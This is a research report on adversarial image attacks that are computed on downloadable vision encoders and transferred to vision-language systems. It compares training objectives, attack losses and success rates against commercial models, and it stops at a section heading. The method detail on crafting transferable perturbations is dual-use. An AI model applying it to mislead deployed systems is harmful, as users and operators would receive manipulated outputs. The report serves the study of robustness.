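# How an encoder's training objective affects adversarial transfer to vision-language systems

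## How an image attack built on one encoder reaches a vision-language system

A vision-language system, such as a chat assistant that describes photographs, takes an image and some text and answers in text. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that such a system answers wrongly about it. Computing the alteration takes gradients, which require access to the network's weights, and the makers of commercial systems keep those private. Attackers therefore compute the alteration on a different network that anyone can download. They rely on transfer, which means that an alteration that misleads one network often misleads another. The network they download is normally a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors. Developers train encoders with different objectives, such as matching pictures with captions, matching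 two views of one picture, or naming the object in a picture. This report is about how much transfer depends on the encoder's training objective.

### The budget, the surrogate and the target

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the altered image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ the perturbation, and they require the size of δ to stay below a perturbation budget ε. Size can be measured in several ways, but most work on vision-language systems uses the infinity norm, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 16 lets a value of 120 become anything from 104 to 136, and the attacker may change all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by the full 16.

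The attack's success rate depends heavily on the budget. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o with their M-Attack method and succeeded with 95% of images at a budget of 16, 82% at 8 and 26% at 4. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5, the success rates at those budgets were 29%, 5% and 1%.

The attacker computes δ on a downloadable encoder, called the surrogate, and then gives the altered image to another system, called the target. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) set out conditions that later papers mostly share. The attacker doesn't know the target's weights, can change the image only slightly, cannot change the text of the question, and wants a particular wrong answer. They computed images on openly available models, including CLIP, which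 OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and tested them on systems such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. An attacker who can query the target many times may use its answers to refine the image, but the comparisons discussed here exclude this because repeated queries would make the surrogate's contribution harder to isolate.

The approach still works on current commercial systems. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) reports success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, with four CLIP encoders as surrogates.

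### From pixels to words

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe the typical system as three parts in a row:

answer = L( M( f(image) ), prompt )

The vision encoder f processes the image first. If it is a vision transformer, as most are, it cuts the image into a fixed grid of square patches and computes a vector for each, usually with one more for the whole image. The patch size is the side length of a patch in pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches at patch size 14 and 49 at patch size 32. The connector M, often a small network, then maps the encoder's vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model L takes those vectors and the user's prompt and writes the answer.

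In this design, the language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder's vectors, so an attacker who moves those vectors far enough changes the answer without touching the language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the vision encoder. It is effective on several systems and needs much less memory and time than an attack on the encoder and language model together. Results on OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, are consistent with this. Li and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded 94% of the time on o1 and 95% on GPT-4o. They suggest that the reasoning happens in text while the vision components stay much the same.

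Zhang and colleagues point out that a perturbation computed on a surrogate must therefore meet two requirements. It must change the vectors produced by the target's encoder, which may have a different patch size or different training data, and that change must still alter the output text after the vectors pass through the connector and the language model. Zhang and colleagues mapped which patches of an image mattered most to different models and compared the top fifth of patches in each map. For one CLIP encoder and LLaVA, the overlap, measured as shared area over combined area, was 0.112. Two random choices of a fifth of the patches would overlap by about 0.111, so on this measure the encoder's map was practically no help in predicting which patches LLaVA relied on. The overlap between CLIP and SigLIP, a similar encoder, was 0.156 or 0.095 depending on the CLIP model. Some perturbations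 transfer well despite these low overlaps, which suggests that patch-importance maps miss much of what the models have in common.

### The feature-matching objective

Since the attacker cannot compute the target's answer, the usual attack works on the surrogate's vectors instead. The attacker picks a target image that shows what the system should wrongly describe, say a sports car, and solves

maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

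where f is now the surrogate and cos is the cosine similarity: 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, 0 for two at right angles. The vectors f produces are called embeddings. In practice the attacker computes the gradient of the similarity with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel value a little in the direction that raises it, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats, typically a few hundred times. With several surrogates (an ensemble) the attacker sums or averages their similarities.

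CLIP embeds captions and pictures in the same space, so an attacker with a target text can perturb an image to match either the text itself or a picture of what it describes. Zhao and colleagues tried both in 2023. On a CLIP encoder with patch size 32, an unrelated photograph scored 0.142 for similarity to the chosen text, and a generated picture of what the text described scored 0.313. Perturbing the photograph towards that picture raised its score to 0.302, while perturbing it towards the text raised it to 0.570, nearly double the generated picture's score. Yet later papers, including one by Li and colleagues, credit the 2023 work with showing that matching the image to a picture transfers better.

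*GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) tested attacks made with full access to the encoder on captioning programs attached to it. Closer alignment with the target text did not reliably produce more wrong captions. The likely reason is that encoders like CLIP place images and captions in separate regions of the shared space, so an image pushed right up against a caption's embedding lands where ordinary images do not. Adding a term that kept the perturbed image nearer to the image side of the gap between these regions raised success with one captioner from 44.0% to 57.4%, compared with 2.0% by chance for unaltered images.

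High similarity on the surrogate is a poor predictor of success on other models, including in image-to-image matching. Li and colleagues compared matching whole images with matching random crops of them, with a new crop at each step. Whole-image matching reached the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial targets. The optimiser had evidently found changes that raised similarity on those surrogates but had little effect on any other network.

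An untargeted attack uses no target image. The attacker maximises the distance between f(x + δ) and f(x), so that the embedding moves away from its starting point. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) used the squared distance, summed over three surrogates, against Google's Bard, and sorted the failures into misdescription, blindness (Bard answered as if it could not see the picture) and refusal. Any of these counts as a success if the attacker only needs a wrong output. A targeted attack is much harder because it must bring the embedding near one chosen point. *Chain of Attack* (2024) found it far easier to make large systems give unrelated answers than to get the chosen one, so an encoder's success rate on one task should not be used to estimate its rate on the other.

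### Why the two models' gradients must agree

What has to be true of two networks for a perturbation to carry over? *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), written about classifiers before vision-language systems of this kind existed, gives an answer that needs only first-order calculus. Take ℓ_T to be the quantity in the target that the attacker wants to raise: the error on the right answer for an untargeted attack, or the score of the chosen description for a targeted one. Call it the loss in either case. For a small perturbation,

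ℓ_T(x + δ) ≈ ℓ_T(x) + δ · g_T

where g_T is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixels, and the dot means: multiply pixel by pixel and add up. The attacker would like to make δ · g_T large but does not know g_T. What the attacker has is g_S, the gradient on the surrogate. Under a cap of ε per pixel, the choice that raises the surrogate's loss most is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the sign of g_S. The size of each entry in g_S plays no part in this. The target's gain is then

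ε × ( sign(g_S) · g_T )

and it can never exceed ε times the sum of the absolute values in g_T, which is what an attacker with full access to the target would get.

Four pixels are enough to see it work. Let the surrogate's gradient be (3, −1, 2, −2) and the target's (2, 1, 1, −3).

| Pixel | Surrogate's gradient | Step taken | Target's gradient | Change in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
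| 1 | 3 | +ε | 2 | +2ε |
| 2 | −1 | −ε | 1 | −ε |
| 3 | 2 | +ε | 1 | +ε |
| 4 | −2 | −ε | −3 | +3ε |

The total is 5ε. With full access to the target, the attacker would have gained (2 + 1 + 1 + 3)ε = 7ε. The gradients differ in sign only at pixel 2, where the attacker loses ε instead of gaining it, so the total falls by twice that pixel's weight. If the signs had differed only at pixel 4, the total would have been just ε. Matching signs therefore matter most at the pixels to which the target is most sensitive, regardless of their importance to the surrogate.

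Real images have many thousands of pixel values, so even weak agreement between the two gradients can add up to a substantial gain if it is consistent. If all the target's gradient entries were equally large and the signs matched at 55% of them, the attacker would get 10% of the possible gain. With signs chosen at random, the expected gain is zero. When the budget limits the overall length of δ instead of each pixel, the fraction of the possible gain equals the cosine similarity between the two gradients, about 0.79 in the example. Later work, including *S⁴ST* (2024), uses that cosine as a direct measure of transferability.

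The target's gradient with respect to the pixels passes through its vision encoder, so it depends on how each pixel changes each component of the encoder's vectors. Training shapes that dependence, so the training objective could also affect transfer. If training makes two encoders sensitive to the same changes in an image, their gradients should agree more often and perturbations should transfer between them more easily. Whether a shared objective has this effect is an empirical question.

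The formula also implies that the maximum gain depends only on the target, so no surrogate can achieve a large gain against a target with small gradients. A fair comparison of surrogates therefore uses the same target for all of them.

The approximation describes one small step, but an attack takes hundreds, and both gradients change along the way. According to *S⁴ST*, an ordinary targeted attack soon makes the surrogate behave differently from the other models, even where they agreed at the start. In vision transformers, the gradients are fragile even before the attack begins. Zhao and colleagues found in 2026 that two random crops of the same picture, passed through the same encoder, gave gradients with a cosine similarity below 0.1 once the crops shared less than about four fifths of their combined area. They attribute this to the fixed patch grid, because a small shift changes which pixels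 fall into each patch and attention spreads the difference to all the patches. ResNet-50, a convolutional network without such a grid, kept a consistent gradient pattern. If shifting the grid over one image can undo the agreement within a single network, transfer between two encoders with different patch sizes is harder from the start, regardless of their training objectives.

### How researchers score success

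A vision-language system answers in free text, so a person or a model must judge whether an answer counts as a success. Li and colleagues introduced two measures that much of the recent work follows. For the attack success rate, the target system describes both the perturbed image and the attacker's target image, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The rate is the share of attacks that score above 0.3. For the keyword matching rate, people label each target image with a few words (kid, eating, cake), and a language model checks how many of them, or their near-synonyms, appear in the description of the perturbed image. The lenient version requires at least one keyword to match, and the strict version requires all of them. An older measure, the CLIP score, is the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and a reference text. It means little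 without a baseline, so *MAA* (2025) reports the score between clean images and a shuffled set of them.

An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on the threshold for counting it as a success. In the judging model's instructions, a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 means "same general theme but different descriptions", and the subject must be the same only at 0.5 or above. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, scored a single set of attacks on GPT-4o at five thresholds. The success rate was 94.8% at 0.3, 75.1% at 0.5, 57.9% at 0.7, 37.2% at 0.8 and 11.2% at 0.9. The choice of threshold can also change which of two methods ranks higher. On a thousand images shown to Claude 3.5, Li and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded less often than AnyAttack at a threshold of 0.3 (19.4% against 21.1%) but more often at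 0.5 (5.5% against 4.6%).

Using the same success threshold does not make two papers' results comparable. Li and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both ran AttackVLM, the 2023 feature-matching method, on GPT-4o with the same surrogate, a budget of 16 and a threshold of 0.3. Li's group reported a success rate of 2% on 100 images, and Jia's group reported 69.9% on 1,000. That gap is too large to be sampling error, so the two groups presumably implemented the method differently. Papers also use different judges. The earlier work used GPT-4o to match keywords, while Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol for scoring in 2026. Comparisons between surrogates are safest within a single paper, with the same images, judge and target.

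### One objective, three very different surrogates

Even within one paper, a gap between two surrogates can have several causes. Jia and colleagues ran AttackVLM separately with three CLIP encoders, all trained to match images with captions. The success rates below are percentages at the 0.5 threshold.

| Surrogate | Patch size | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
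| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 16 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 31.4 | 0.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 32 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 4.8 |
| CLIP ViT-g/14 (LAION data) | 14 | 39.7 | 28.9 | 46.3 | 0.3 |

With the training objective held constant, the rate on GPT-4o varies more than sevenfold. The surrogate with the highest rate has the smallest patches, but it is also by far the largest of the three and was trained on a different collection of web data, so any of these could explain its lead. The first two rows are closer to a controlled comparison because those encoders are equally large and differ mainly in patch size. On GPT-4o, the rate for patch size 16 is three times that for patch size 32. On Claude 3.5 the order reverses, and the encoder with patch size 32 is the only one of the three with appreciable success.

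Encoders from different families usually differ in training data, model size and patch size as well as in objective. CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, have different losses, but they also learned from different images, and the versions researchers download may also differ in size and patch size. If attacks built on CLIP transfer to some target three times as well as attacks built on DINOv2, the objective may be the reason, but patch size alone produced a gap of that order between two CLIP models. To isolate the objective, researchers would have to train encoders of one architecture on the same images and change only the loss. Most published comparisons instead use encoders that developers have already released.

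## What each training objective rewards an encoder for

Training adjusts an encoder's weights to lower the loss, a number computed from the encoder's output. The encoder tends to keep information about a picture in its vectors if that information helps lower the loss, and it can drop the rest without raising the loss. A perturbation transfers when the surrogate and the target are sensitive to the same pixel changes, so each loss formula suggests a prediction about transfer.

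Predictions drawn from an objective's formula are uncertain, because an encoder may keep information that the objective allows it to drop. Vectors that hardly move when a picture is blurred or compressed can also move a long way under a perturbation computed to move them. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) found that classification and segmentation systems built on DINOv2 had robustness (resistance to ordinary damage) but not security (resistance to attacks). The predictions below are therefore hypotheses that only measurements of transfer can confirm.

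### Matching pictures with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder together with a text encoder. Each step takes a batch of N pictures and their N captions, with N set at 32,768. A linear layer maps each encoder's output into a shared space, where every vector has length 1, so the dot product of a picture's vector xᵢ and a caption's vector yⱼ is their cosine similarity. The loss is

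L_CLIP = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm contains the probability of the right caption for picture i among all the captions in the batch, and the second contains the probability of the right picture for caption i. The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, starts at 0.07. Lowering it makes the probabilities more sensitive to small differences in similarity.

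Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 to two others, and τ is 0.05. Dividing by τ gives 6, 4 and 2, whose exponentials are about 403.4, 54.6 and 7.4. The right caption gets a probability of 403.4/465.4, or about 0.87, and the loss for this picture is −log 0.87, or about 0.14. The wrong captions get probabilities of about 0.117 and 0.016. The gradient for each wrong similarity is proportional to its probability, so training pushes the picture away from the closer wrong caption about seven times as hard as from the other. Training therefore most rewards the encoder for keeping information that separates the right caption from the most similar wrong ones in the batch. A random batch of web captions rarely contains two that differ only in which animal is chasing which, so the encoder can usually achieve a low loss without representing such relations.

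The loss depends only on the differences between similarities. Adding 0.5 to all three similarities leaves the probability at 0.87, so a picture can lie far from its own caption as long as the wrong captions lie farther away. The loss can therefore be low despite the gap between image and caption regions that Sawai and Zhou had to work around.

SigLIP drops the competition between captions. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every picture-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question:

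L_SigLIP = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ ( t xᵢ·yⱼ + b ) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. Training adjusts both the scale t, which starts at 10, and the bias b, which starts at −10. The bias is there because wrong pairs vastly outnumber true ones. When all similarities are near zero and there is no bias, the 32,767 wrong captions for one picture contribute about 22,700 to the loss and the right one 0.7. With the starting bias, the wrong captions contribute about 1.5 and the right one about 10. The sign of b here follows the paper's pseudocode and the restatement in *BiCLIP* (2026), because the paper's typeset formula has the opposite sign, which doesn't fit a starting value of −10.

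CLIP's loss and SigLIP's sigmoid loss both reward the encoder for distinguishing an image's own caption from other captions. In training, the sigmoid loss performed better than CLIP's at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the difference shrank at larger ones. If the training objective determines how well attacks transfer, using SigLIP instead of CLIP as the surrogate should have little effect on transfer, other things being equal.

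Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue in *DINOv2* that captions only approximate the information in a picture, so an encoder trained on them may not represent pixel-level detail. This may not hinder an attacker, because a vision-language system also answers in words, and the content it uses from its encoder should overlap heavily with what captions mention. Perturbations computed on caption-matched encoders should therefore transfer best, especially when the attacker wants the system to give a chosen description. Targets such as LLaVA, whose own encoder is a CLIP model, are a poor test of this prediction, because data or weights shared with the attacker's encoder could produce the same result.

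### Matching views of one picture

DINO needs no text. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, used two copies of one network, a student and a teacher, which process different crops of the same picture. Each network outputs K scores with no preassigned meaning, and a softmax with its own temperature turns them into probabilities, P_s for the student and P_t for the teacher. The loss is

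L_DINO = −Σₓ Σₓ′ Σₖ P_t(x)ₖ log P_s(x′)ₖ

where x runs over the large crops and x′ over all the other crops of that picture. The student receives crops of every size and the teacher only the large ones. With two large crops and eight small ones, the default according to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), the sum has 18 terms for each picture. Two of them match one large crop with the other, and 16 match a small crop with a large one. Most of the loss thus rewards the student for inferring the content of the whole picture from a fragment.

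Gradient descent updates only the student, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks' outputs could match perfectly by being the same for every picture, which would make the vectors useless. To prevent this, Caron and colleagues subtract a running mean from the teacher's scores, which stops any one output from dominating, and use a low teacher temperature, which stops the probabilities from becoming uniform.

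DINO's training also shifts colours at random, blurs some crops and inverts the bright pixels in others. This rewards the encoder for keeping what these changes preserve, mainly the shapes and arrangement of things, and lets it discard exact colours and fine detail. CLIP's only augmentation is cropping, so its training doesn't encourage the encoder to ignore colour in this way, and captions often mention colour. DINO's loss also doesn't favour the things people name, so wallpaper that appears in two crops helps match them as well as a face does.

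A perturbation computed on DINO should therefore disturb shape and layout, which may be enough for an untargeted attack. Targeted attacks should transfer less well from DINO than from CLIP, because an image can move closer to the target image in DINO's space by taking on properties that no description would mention.

DINOv2 keeps this loss and adds one for individual patches. Oquab and colleagues hide some of the student's patches but none of the teacher's, and train the student to match the teacher's output at each hidden position i:

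L_iBOT = −Σᵢ Σₖ p_t,ᵢₖ log p_s,ᵢₖ

The student has to predict the teacher's vector for the patch rather than its pixels, which rewards encoding what kind of thing belongs there. A third term, L_spread = −(1/n) Σᵢ log dᵢ, spreads the vectors out, where dᵢ is the distance from image i's vector to the nearest other vector in a batch of n images. The first training phase of the 2025 successor, *DINOv3*, uses the sum L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 L_spread.

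In long training runs the whole-picture loss gradually comes to dominate. *DINOv3* reports that patch vectors grow more similar to the whole-image vector, and that segmentation, which depends on telling patches apart, gets worse after about 200,000 steps while classification keeps improving. The remedy is a further loss,

L_Gram = ‖ X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ ‖²

where the rows of X_S are the student's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds those of an earlier version of the teacher. Each entry in the two products is the similarity between two patches. The loss holds those similarities near their earlier values and leaves the vectors otherwise free to move.

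### Rebuilding hidden patches

A masked autoencoder, or MAE, learns by filling in missing parts of a picture. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide three quarters of the patches at random. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with patch size 16, that leaves the encoder 49 patches out of 196. A small second network, the decoder, takes the encoder's vectors and predicts the pixels of the other 147. If M is the set of hidden patches and d the number of pixel values in each, the loss is the mean squared error

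L_MAE = (1/|M|d) Σᵢ∈M ‖ x̂ᵢ − xᵢ ‖²

Developers discard MAE's decoder after training. The objective rewards the encoder for keeping anything that helps predict pixels, including colour, grain and the direction of an edge. Recognising a dog helps only as far as it improves the prediction of its fur. He et al. found that adding random colour changes, a staple of DINO's training, made MAE worse. Accuracy also fell slightly when they reduced each patch to its main components and trained MAE to reconstruct those instead. They conclude that fine detail is useful to the method.

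MAE's vectors contain information about objects, but it is hard to extract. A linear classifier on the frozen vectors reached 73.5% on ImageNet, while He and colleagues reached 84.9% by retraining the whole network and 81.0% by retraining only the last transformer block. If object identity does not lie along simple directions in MAE's space, the usual feature-matching attack can make two images similar there without making them show the same thing.

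Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, come close to isolating the effect of the objective. They compared two encoders with the same architecture, patch size (16) and ImageNet training images. MoCo v3 was trained to match views of an image, and SimMIM to rebuild hidden patches. MoCo v3 relied more on coarse structure and shape, while SimMIM relied more on fine structure and texture. Random noise at high spatial frequencies lowered SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo v3's. DINO's attention patterns were similar to MoCo v3's, and MAE's were similar to SimMIM's.

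Perturbations computed on MAE should carry more local texture and so should transfer poorly to systems that identify objects and scenes. Sensitivity to fine noise makes a surrogate respond to the faint patterns that a small perturbation budget allows, but this helps transfer only if the target is sensitive to the same patterns.

### Predicting the words of a caption

A captioning model joins the image encoder to a text decoder that predicts each word wₖ from the picture and the words before it:

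L_cap = −Σₖ log p( wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, image )

Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, point out that this loss weights a caption's words unevenly. The decoder can predict "Bridge" after "Golden Gate" almost without using the image, so later words may contribute less to the encoder's training than early ones. For three quarters of the training examples, they therefore hid the earlier words and had the decoder predict every word from the image alone, which turns each term into log p( wₖ | image ).

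Radford and colleagues first tried captioning but abandoned it as inefficient. Their captioning model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a model that predicted the caption's words without their order. Switching from word prediction to matching images to captions made training another four times as efficient. Captions for similar pictures vary greatly in their exact wording, which an encoder trained with a matching loss does not have to predict.

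Tschannen and colleagues reopened the question with a controlled comparison. They trained captioning and contrastive encoders with the same architecture on the same billion image-text pairs, for the same number of examples and with nearly equal computation. They then froze each encoder and trained a new text decoder on top of it, a setup similar to a vision-language system. The results are for patch size 16. CIDEr measures agreement with human captions, and the other rows show the percentage correct.

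| Test of the frozen encoder | Captioning | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 117.9 | 116.3 |
| Flickr captions (CIDEr) | 80.5 | 77.1 |
| Questions about text in the picture | 62.2 | 56.5 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 68.3 | 66.7 |

The two encoders perform similarly on most tests, and the clearest difference is in reading text. The gap is much larger on SugarCrepe, a benchmark in which the model must choose between a true caption and a subtly false one. When the false caption swapped elements of the true one, the basic captioning model was right 84.0% of the time and the contrastive model 63.2% (chance is 50%). But the scores also depend on how each model processes text, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the image encoder. ARO, an older test of the same kind, is worse evidence because a decoder trained without any pictures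 scored almost as well on it as the captioning models.

Captioning encoders also had a clear advantage on captions and questions when Tschannen and colleagues attached a frozen, pretrained language model and trained only the layers connecting it to the encoder. If a captioning encoder stores content in a form that language models can use easily, perturbations computed on it should transfer at least as well as those from a contrastive encoder trained on the same data. They should transfer best where the answer depends on written text or on relations between objects. The gap is probably not large, because the two types of encoder scored nearly the same on most of the tests.

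### Naming the class

A supervised classifier computes a score sₖ for each class, and its loss for a picture of class c is the cross-entropy

L_class = −log( exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) )

Supervised classification uses the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss, with a fixed list of class names in place of a changing set of captions. The correct answer for one picture carries a similar amount of information in both cases, about 10 bits for one of 1,000 classes and 15 bits for one of 32,768 captions. But because the classes stay the same throughout training, the encoder can discard whatever varies within a class, such as the setting, the number of objects or what they are doing. With CLIP, any of these details might be needed to pick the right caption from a new set.

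Caron and colleagues criticize labels for reducing a picture to a single concept from a fixed list. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) repeat this criticism in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* as a reason to build attacks on other encoders. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) cites a test that supports this criticism, which measured how well an encoder's attention maps match the true outlines of objects. With the same training pictures, DINO's maps scored 45.9 and a supervised transformer's scored 27.3. But attention maps show only where the network draws information from, so outlines missing from them may still be present in the patch vectors.

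Class labels probably leave much of a picture's content unrepresented, so perturbations computed on a classifier may change what a vision-language system calls the main object without changing the rest of its description. Making the system describe a chosen scene should be harder still, because most of what makes up a scene has no class.

### Encoders with several objectives

Recent encoders don't always fit one family. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP 2 with the sigmoid loss and a captioning loss at equal weight, then added view matching and hidden-patch prediction for the last fifth of training. They released the encoder without its caption decoder, so it has the same architecture as the original SigLIP and can replace it in existing software. A study that uses SigLIP 2 as its contrastive surrogate is therefore testing four objectives at once. DINOv2 combines view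 matching and hidden-patch prediction, so the original DINO is a cleaner test of view matching.

### Which output an attack can act on

An attacker can try to move any vector inside the surrogate. Pulfer and colleagues define their attack for any combination of the whole-image vector and the patch vectors. They subtract the average vector over many images before measuring similarity, because some encoders' vectors share a large common part. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting the common part (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

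The choice of output matters because each loss shapes some vectors directly and others only through the layers that connect them.

| Encoder | Output that the loss acts on |
|---|---|
| CLIP, SigLIP | One vector for the whole image |
| DINO | One vector for each crop |
| DINOv2, DINOv3 | The whole-image vector and the patch vectors |
| MAE | Patch vectors, by way of the pixel decoder |
| Captioning model | Patch vectors, by way of the text decoder |
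| Supervised classifier | Class scores, computed from one vector |

For CLIP, the natural target is the whole-image vector, the only one that training compares with captions. But many vision-language systems pass the patch vectors to the language model, and a perturbation that changes the whole-image vector may change these less. MAE's loss gives a whole-image vector no meaning, so an attack on MAE should target the patch vectors. The captioning encoders of Tschannen and colleagues fall between CLIP and MAE. They did worse than contrastive encoders when a linear classifier used the average of the patch vectors, but nearly as well when the classifier could learn how to weight the patches. An attack that averages a captioning encoder's patch vectors would therefore probably miss part of what the encoder has learned.

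The objective's effect also varies by layer. Park and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to every layer and found that the patch-rebuilding encoder did better in the early layers and the view-matching encoder in the late ones. SimMIM has almost no decoder, so its last encoder layers do the reconstruction and become less useful for recognising objects. MAE has a separate decoder that does most of the reconstruction, and its encoder retains fine detail in all but the final layer.

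This fits how Wu and colleagues designed a joint attack on DINO and MAE. They targeted the attention step in the next-to-last layer of both encoders, where a transformer computes a query, a key and a value for each patch. The transformer compares queries with keys to determine which patches draw content from which others, and the values carry that content. The attack alters the keys in DINO and the queries in MAE. Wu and colleagues expected the two to complement each other, with DINO contributing changes to structure and MAE changes to texture.

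## Image-text contrastive encoders compared with supervised classifiers

If the objective matters as predicted, a perturbation computed on a supervised classifier should change what a system calls the main object but have less effect on how it describes the rest of the picture. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) come close to testing this in *As Firm As Their Foundations*. They ran the same attack on pairs of encoders with the same architecture but different pretraining. In each pair, one encoder had learned to match images with captions from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and the other had learned to classify images into ImageNet classes.

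The targets were segmentation systems, which assign every pixel in an image to a category described in words. They were scored by mIoU, which is the area where the system's answer and the truth overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the categories. A perfect score is 100, and a lower score means a stronger attack. The score includes grass and sky as well as the main object, so it is a fair test of the prediction. The attack was untargeted, with a budget of 8.

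### The same architecture with different pretraining

The table gives each target's score on unaltered images and on images altered by attacks computed on five surrogates. ViT-B is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-L is a larger convolutional network.

| Target and its encoder | No attack | ViT-B, image-text | ViT-B, classifier | ConvNeXt-L, image-text | ConvNeXt-L, classifier | ConvNeXt-L, image-text, then fine-tuned on ImageNet |
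|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Seg, ViT-B | 46.17 | 4.23 | 24.44 | 23.34 | 35.71 | 21.32 |
| CAT-Seg, ViT-L | 50.35 | 22.44 | 36.92 | 32.09 | 42.83 | 28.72 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-B | 46.21 | 11.57 | 25.47 | 4.35 | 19.37 | 3.82 |
| SED, ConvNeXt-L | 49.57 | 22.49 | 35.46 | 5.65 | 29.32 | 5.14 |
| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50 | 54.85 | 13.25 | 33.57 | 5.30 | 18.06 | 6.43 |
| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50×64 | 60.53 | 30.90 | 49.56 | 7.07 | 31.93 | 8.52 |
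| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | 63.22 | 34.39 | 52.37 | 0.62 | 40.40 | 1.56 |

The image-text encoder was the stronger surrogate in all 14 comparisons. Averaged over the seven targets, the score fell from 53.0 to 19.9 with the image-text ViT-B and to 36.8 with the classifier. With ConvNeXt-L, it fell to 11.2 with the image-text encoder and 31.1 with the classifier. The classifiers still lowered scores substantially, and the ConvNeXt-L classifier cut the smallest FC-CLIP system's score to a third of its normal value.

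Architecture mattered about as much as pretraining. On CAT-Seg with a ViT-B encoder, attacks made with the image-text ConvNeXt-L lowered the score to 23.34, and attacks made with the ViT-B classifier lowered it to 24.44. A surrogate that matched the target only in pretraining was therefore about as weak as one that matched it only in architecture. The most dramatic score in the table, 0.62 on FC-CLIP, may involve little transfer, because FC-CLIP uses a frozen CLIP encoder that may be the same network as the surrogate.

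### Why the attack turns patch vectors

At every layer of the surrogate, the attack compares the vector of each patch in the altered image with the vector of the same patch in the original, and it minimises the sum

Σ_l Σ_p cos( f_l,p(x), f_l,p(x + δ) )

where l runs over the layers and p over the patches and the whole-image vector. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the attack gains only by turning vectors. Hu and colleagues chose it because CLIP's own loss uses it too, though only on the final whole-image vector. Earlier work had found that the patch vectors inside CLIP can be aligned with language in a similar way, which suggests that their direction also carries more meaning than their length.

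A loss based on squared distance can increase without any change in the vector's direction. Moving the vector (3, 4) to (6, 8) gives a squared distance of 25 but leaves the direction the same. Moving it to (5, 0) gives a squared distance of only 20 but lowers the cosine similarity to 0.6. If the rest of the system uses only the direction, a squared-distance attack may use its perturbation budget on changes that have no effect.

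With the image-text ViT-B as surrogate, the squared-distance loss left CAT-Seg ViT-B with a score of 27.25, compared with 4.23 for the cosine loss. Attacking only the whole-image vectors left a score of 22.24, so attacking the patches is much more effective, at least when the target has to label every part of the image.

Hu and colleagues then compared the losses again on the classifier. The cosine loss was still better, but its lead shrank. They report a drop from 23 points to around 11, which matches the result for CAT-Seg ViT-B, but the average lead over all seven targets fell further, from 22.4 points to 7.6. This supports the idea that image-text training makes direction more important.

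The same figures weaken the case for the image-text surrogate. With the squared-distance loss, attacks made with the image-text ViT-B left the targets with an average score of 42.3, compared with 44.4 for the classifier, and the classifier was slightly stronger on two of the seven targets. The gap was about 2 points with this loss and 17 with the other, so most of the image-text encoder's advantage appeared only with an attack designed around the way CLIP was trained. Another loss might suit classifiers equally well, but Hu and colleagues did not look for one.

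### Fine-tuning the image-text encoder on ImageNet

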